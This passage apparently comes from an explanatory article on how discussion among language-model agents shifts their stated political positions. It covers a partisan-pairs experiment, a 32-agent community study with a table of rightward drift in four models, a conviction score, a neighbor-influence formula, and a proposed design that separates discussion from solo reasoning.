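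Like-minded agents sometimes polarized as like-minded people do. Pairs of agents from the same party rarely became more extreme on their own, but when a neutral agent joined them, two Republicans hardened their positions on illegal immigration, and two Democrats did so on gun laws and abortion. The human studies would suggest the opposite, since a neutral member should make a group less like-minded. The neutral agent may have helped the partisans stay in their roles by giving them someone to persuade.

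El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, used much larger groups and found a shift in the opposite direction. Each community had 32 agents based on the same model, with profiles drawn from real survey participants. Each agent was told to regard some neighbors as people it tended to agree with and others as people it tended to disagree with. In eight rounds, the agents read two-sentence messages from their neighbors, then voted to agree or disagree with a political statement. The table shows the share of communities with a right-leaning majority, and how many changed sides.

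| Model | Right-leaning at the start | Right-leaning at the end | Changed from left to right | Changed from right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

Three of the four models drifted right. Group polarization could explain the drift for Gemma, whose communities mostly leaned right already, but not for GPT-4o mini, whose communities mostly leaned left and still moved right. El and colleagues conclude that where a community starts is separate from which way it drifts, but they don't identify what causes the drift.

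The figures come from 480 communities per model but only 12 statements, so a few statements with unusually persuasive right-leaning arguments could account for much of the shift. The researchers also chose the statements on which the agents' answers varied most, because a discussion can't change much when every agent always gives the same answer. These high starting shares therefore don't contradict the usual finding that models lean left.

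The two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect which way positions move, including the roles, statements, models and scoring. Together they show that discussion can move models' stated positions left or right, but they don't establish a general drift in either direction.

El and colleagues also found that "conviction" rose during the discussions in every model. They asked each agent to vote five times per round, averaged the votes (+1 for agree, −1 for disagree) and squared the result. An agent that votes the same way all five times scores 1, and one that splits three to two scores 0.04. This score is closer to a measure of repeatability than of strength of opinion, because an agent could agree only mildly and still do so every time. Discussion made answers more repeatable, whereas reasoning alone made them slightly less repeatable in the models Kour and colleagues tested.

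### Why a discussion among models is not just longer reasoning

Both treatments make models produce more text before a final answer, and El and colleagues suggest that discussion may improve answers to mathematics problems for the same reason that extra computation does. On political questions, the two need separate tests. The formula that El and colleagues fitted to their agents' votes shows why:

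P(agree) = σ(a × F + b × U + g)

F is the sum of the friendly neighbors' current positions, each +1 or −1, and U is the same sum for unfriendly neighbors. The term g is the agent's own leaning on the statement, given its profile. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. On political statements, a ranged from 0.99 to 3.00 across the four models, while b ranged from −0.47 to 0.32. Agents therefore moved strongly toward their friendly neighbors' positions, while unfriendly neighbors affected them only weakly. In Gemma and Llama, agents moved slightly toward the positions of unfriendly neighbors too.

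A model that reasons alone has no neighbors, so F and U are both zero and only g remains. Its reasoning can change its answer only by changing what it concludes from the question and its own text. The agents in this experiment read other agents' messages but were prompted to give each vote immediately, without reasoning. The study therefore measures the effect of interaction with almost no reasoning. A drift to the right in these communities is not evidence that thinking mode, which involves no interaction, moves a model to the right.

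Discussion also adds assigned roles, other agents' stated positions and, in some studies, text from differently trained models. Any of these could change an answer even if the amount of text stayed the same. To separate them, researchers could put the same political questions to one model under four conditions, with the same total number of tokens in the last three:

- a direct answer
- a single long chain of thought
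- a discussion among several copies with no assigned politics
- a chance to read the transcript of such a discussion before answering, without taking part

If the last two conditions gave the same results, this would suggest that the arguments were changing the answers, as Goodin and Niemeyer's jury suggests they can for people. If only taking part changed the answers, the cause would more likely be the exchange itself. Another version of the transcript, listing the copies' positions without their arguments, would test social comparison, as did the experiment in which people learned only where others stood.
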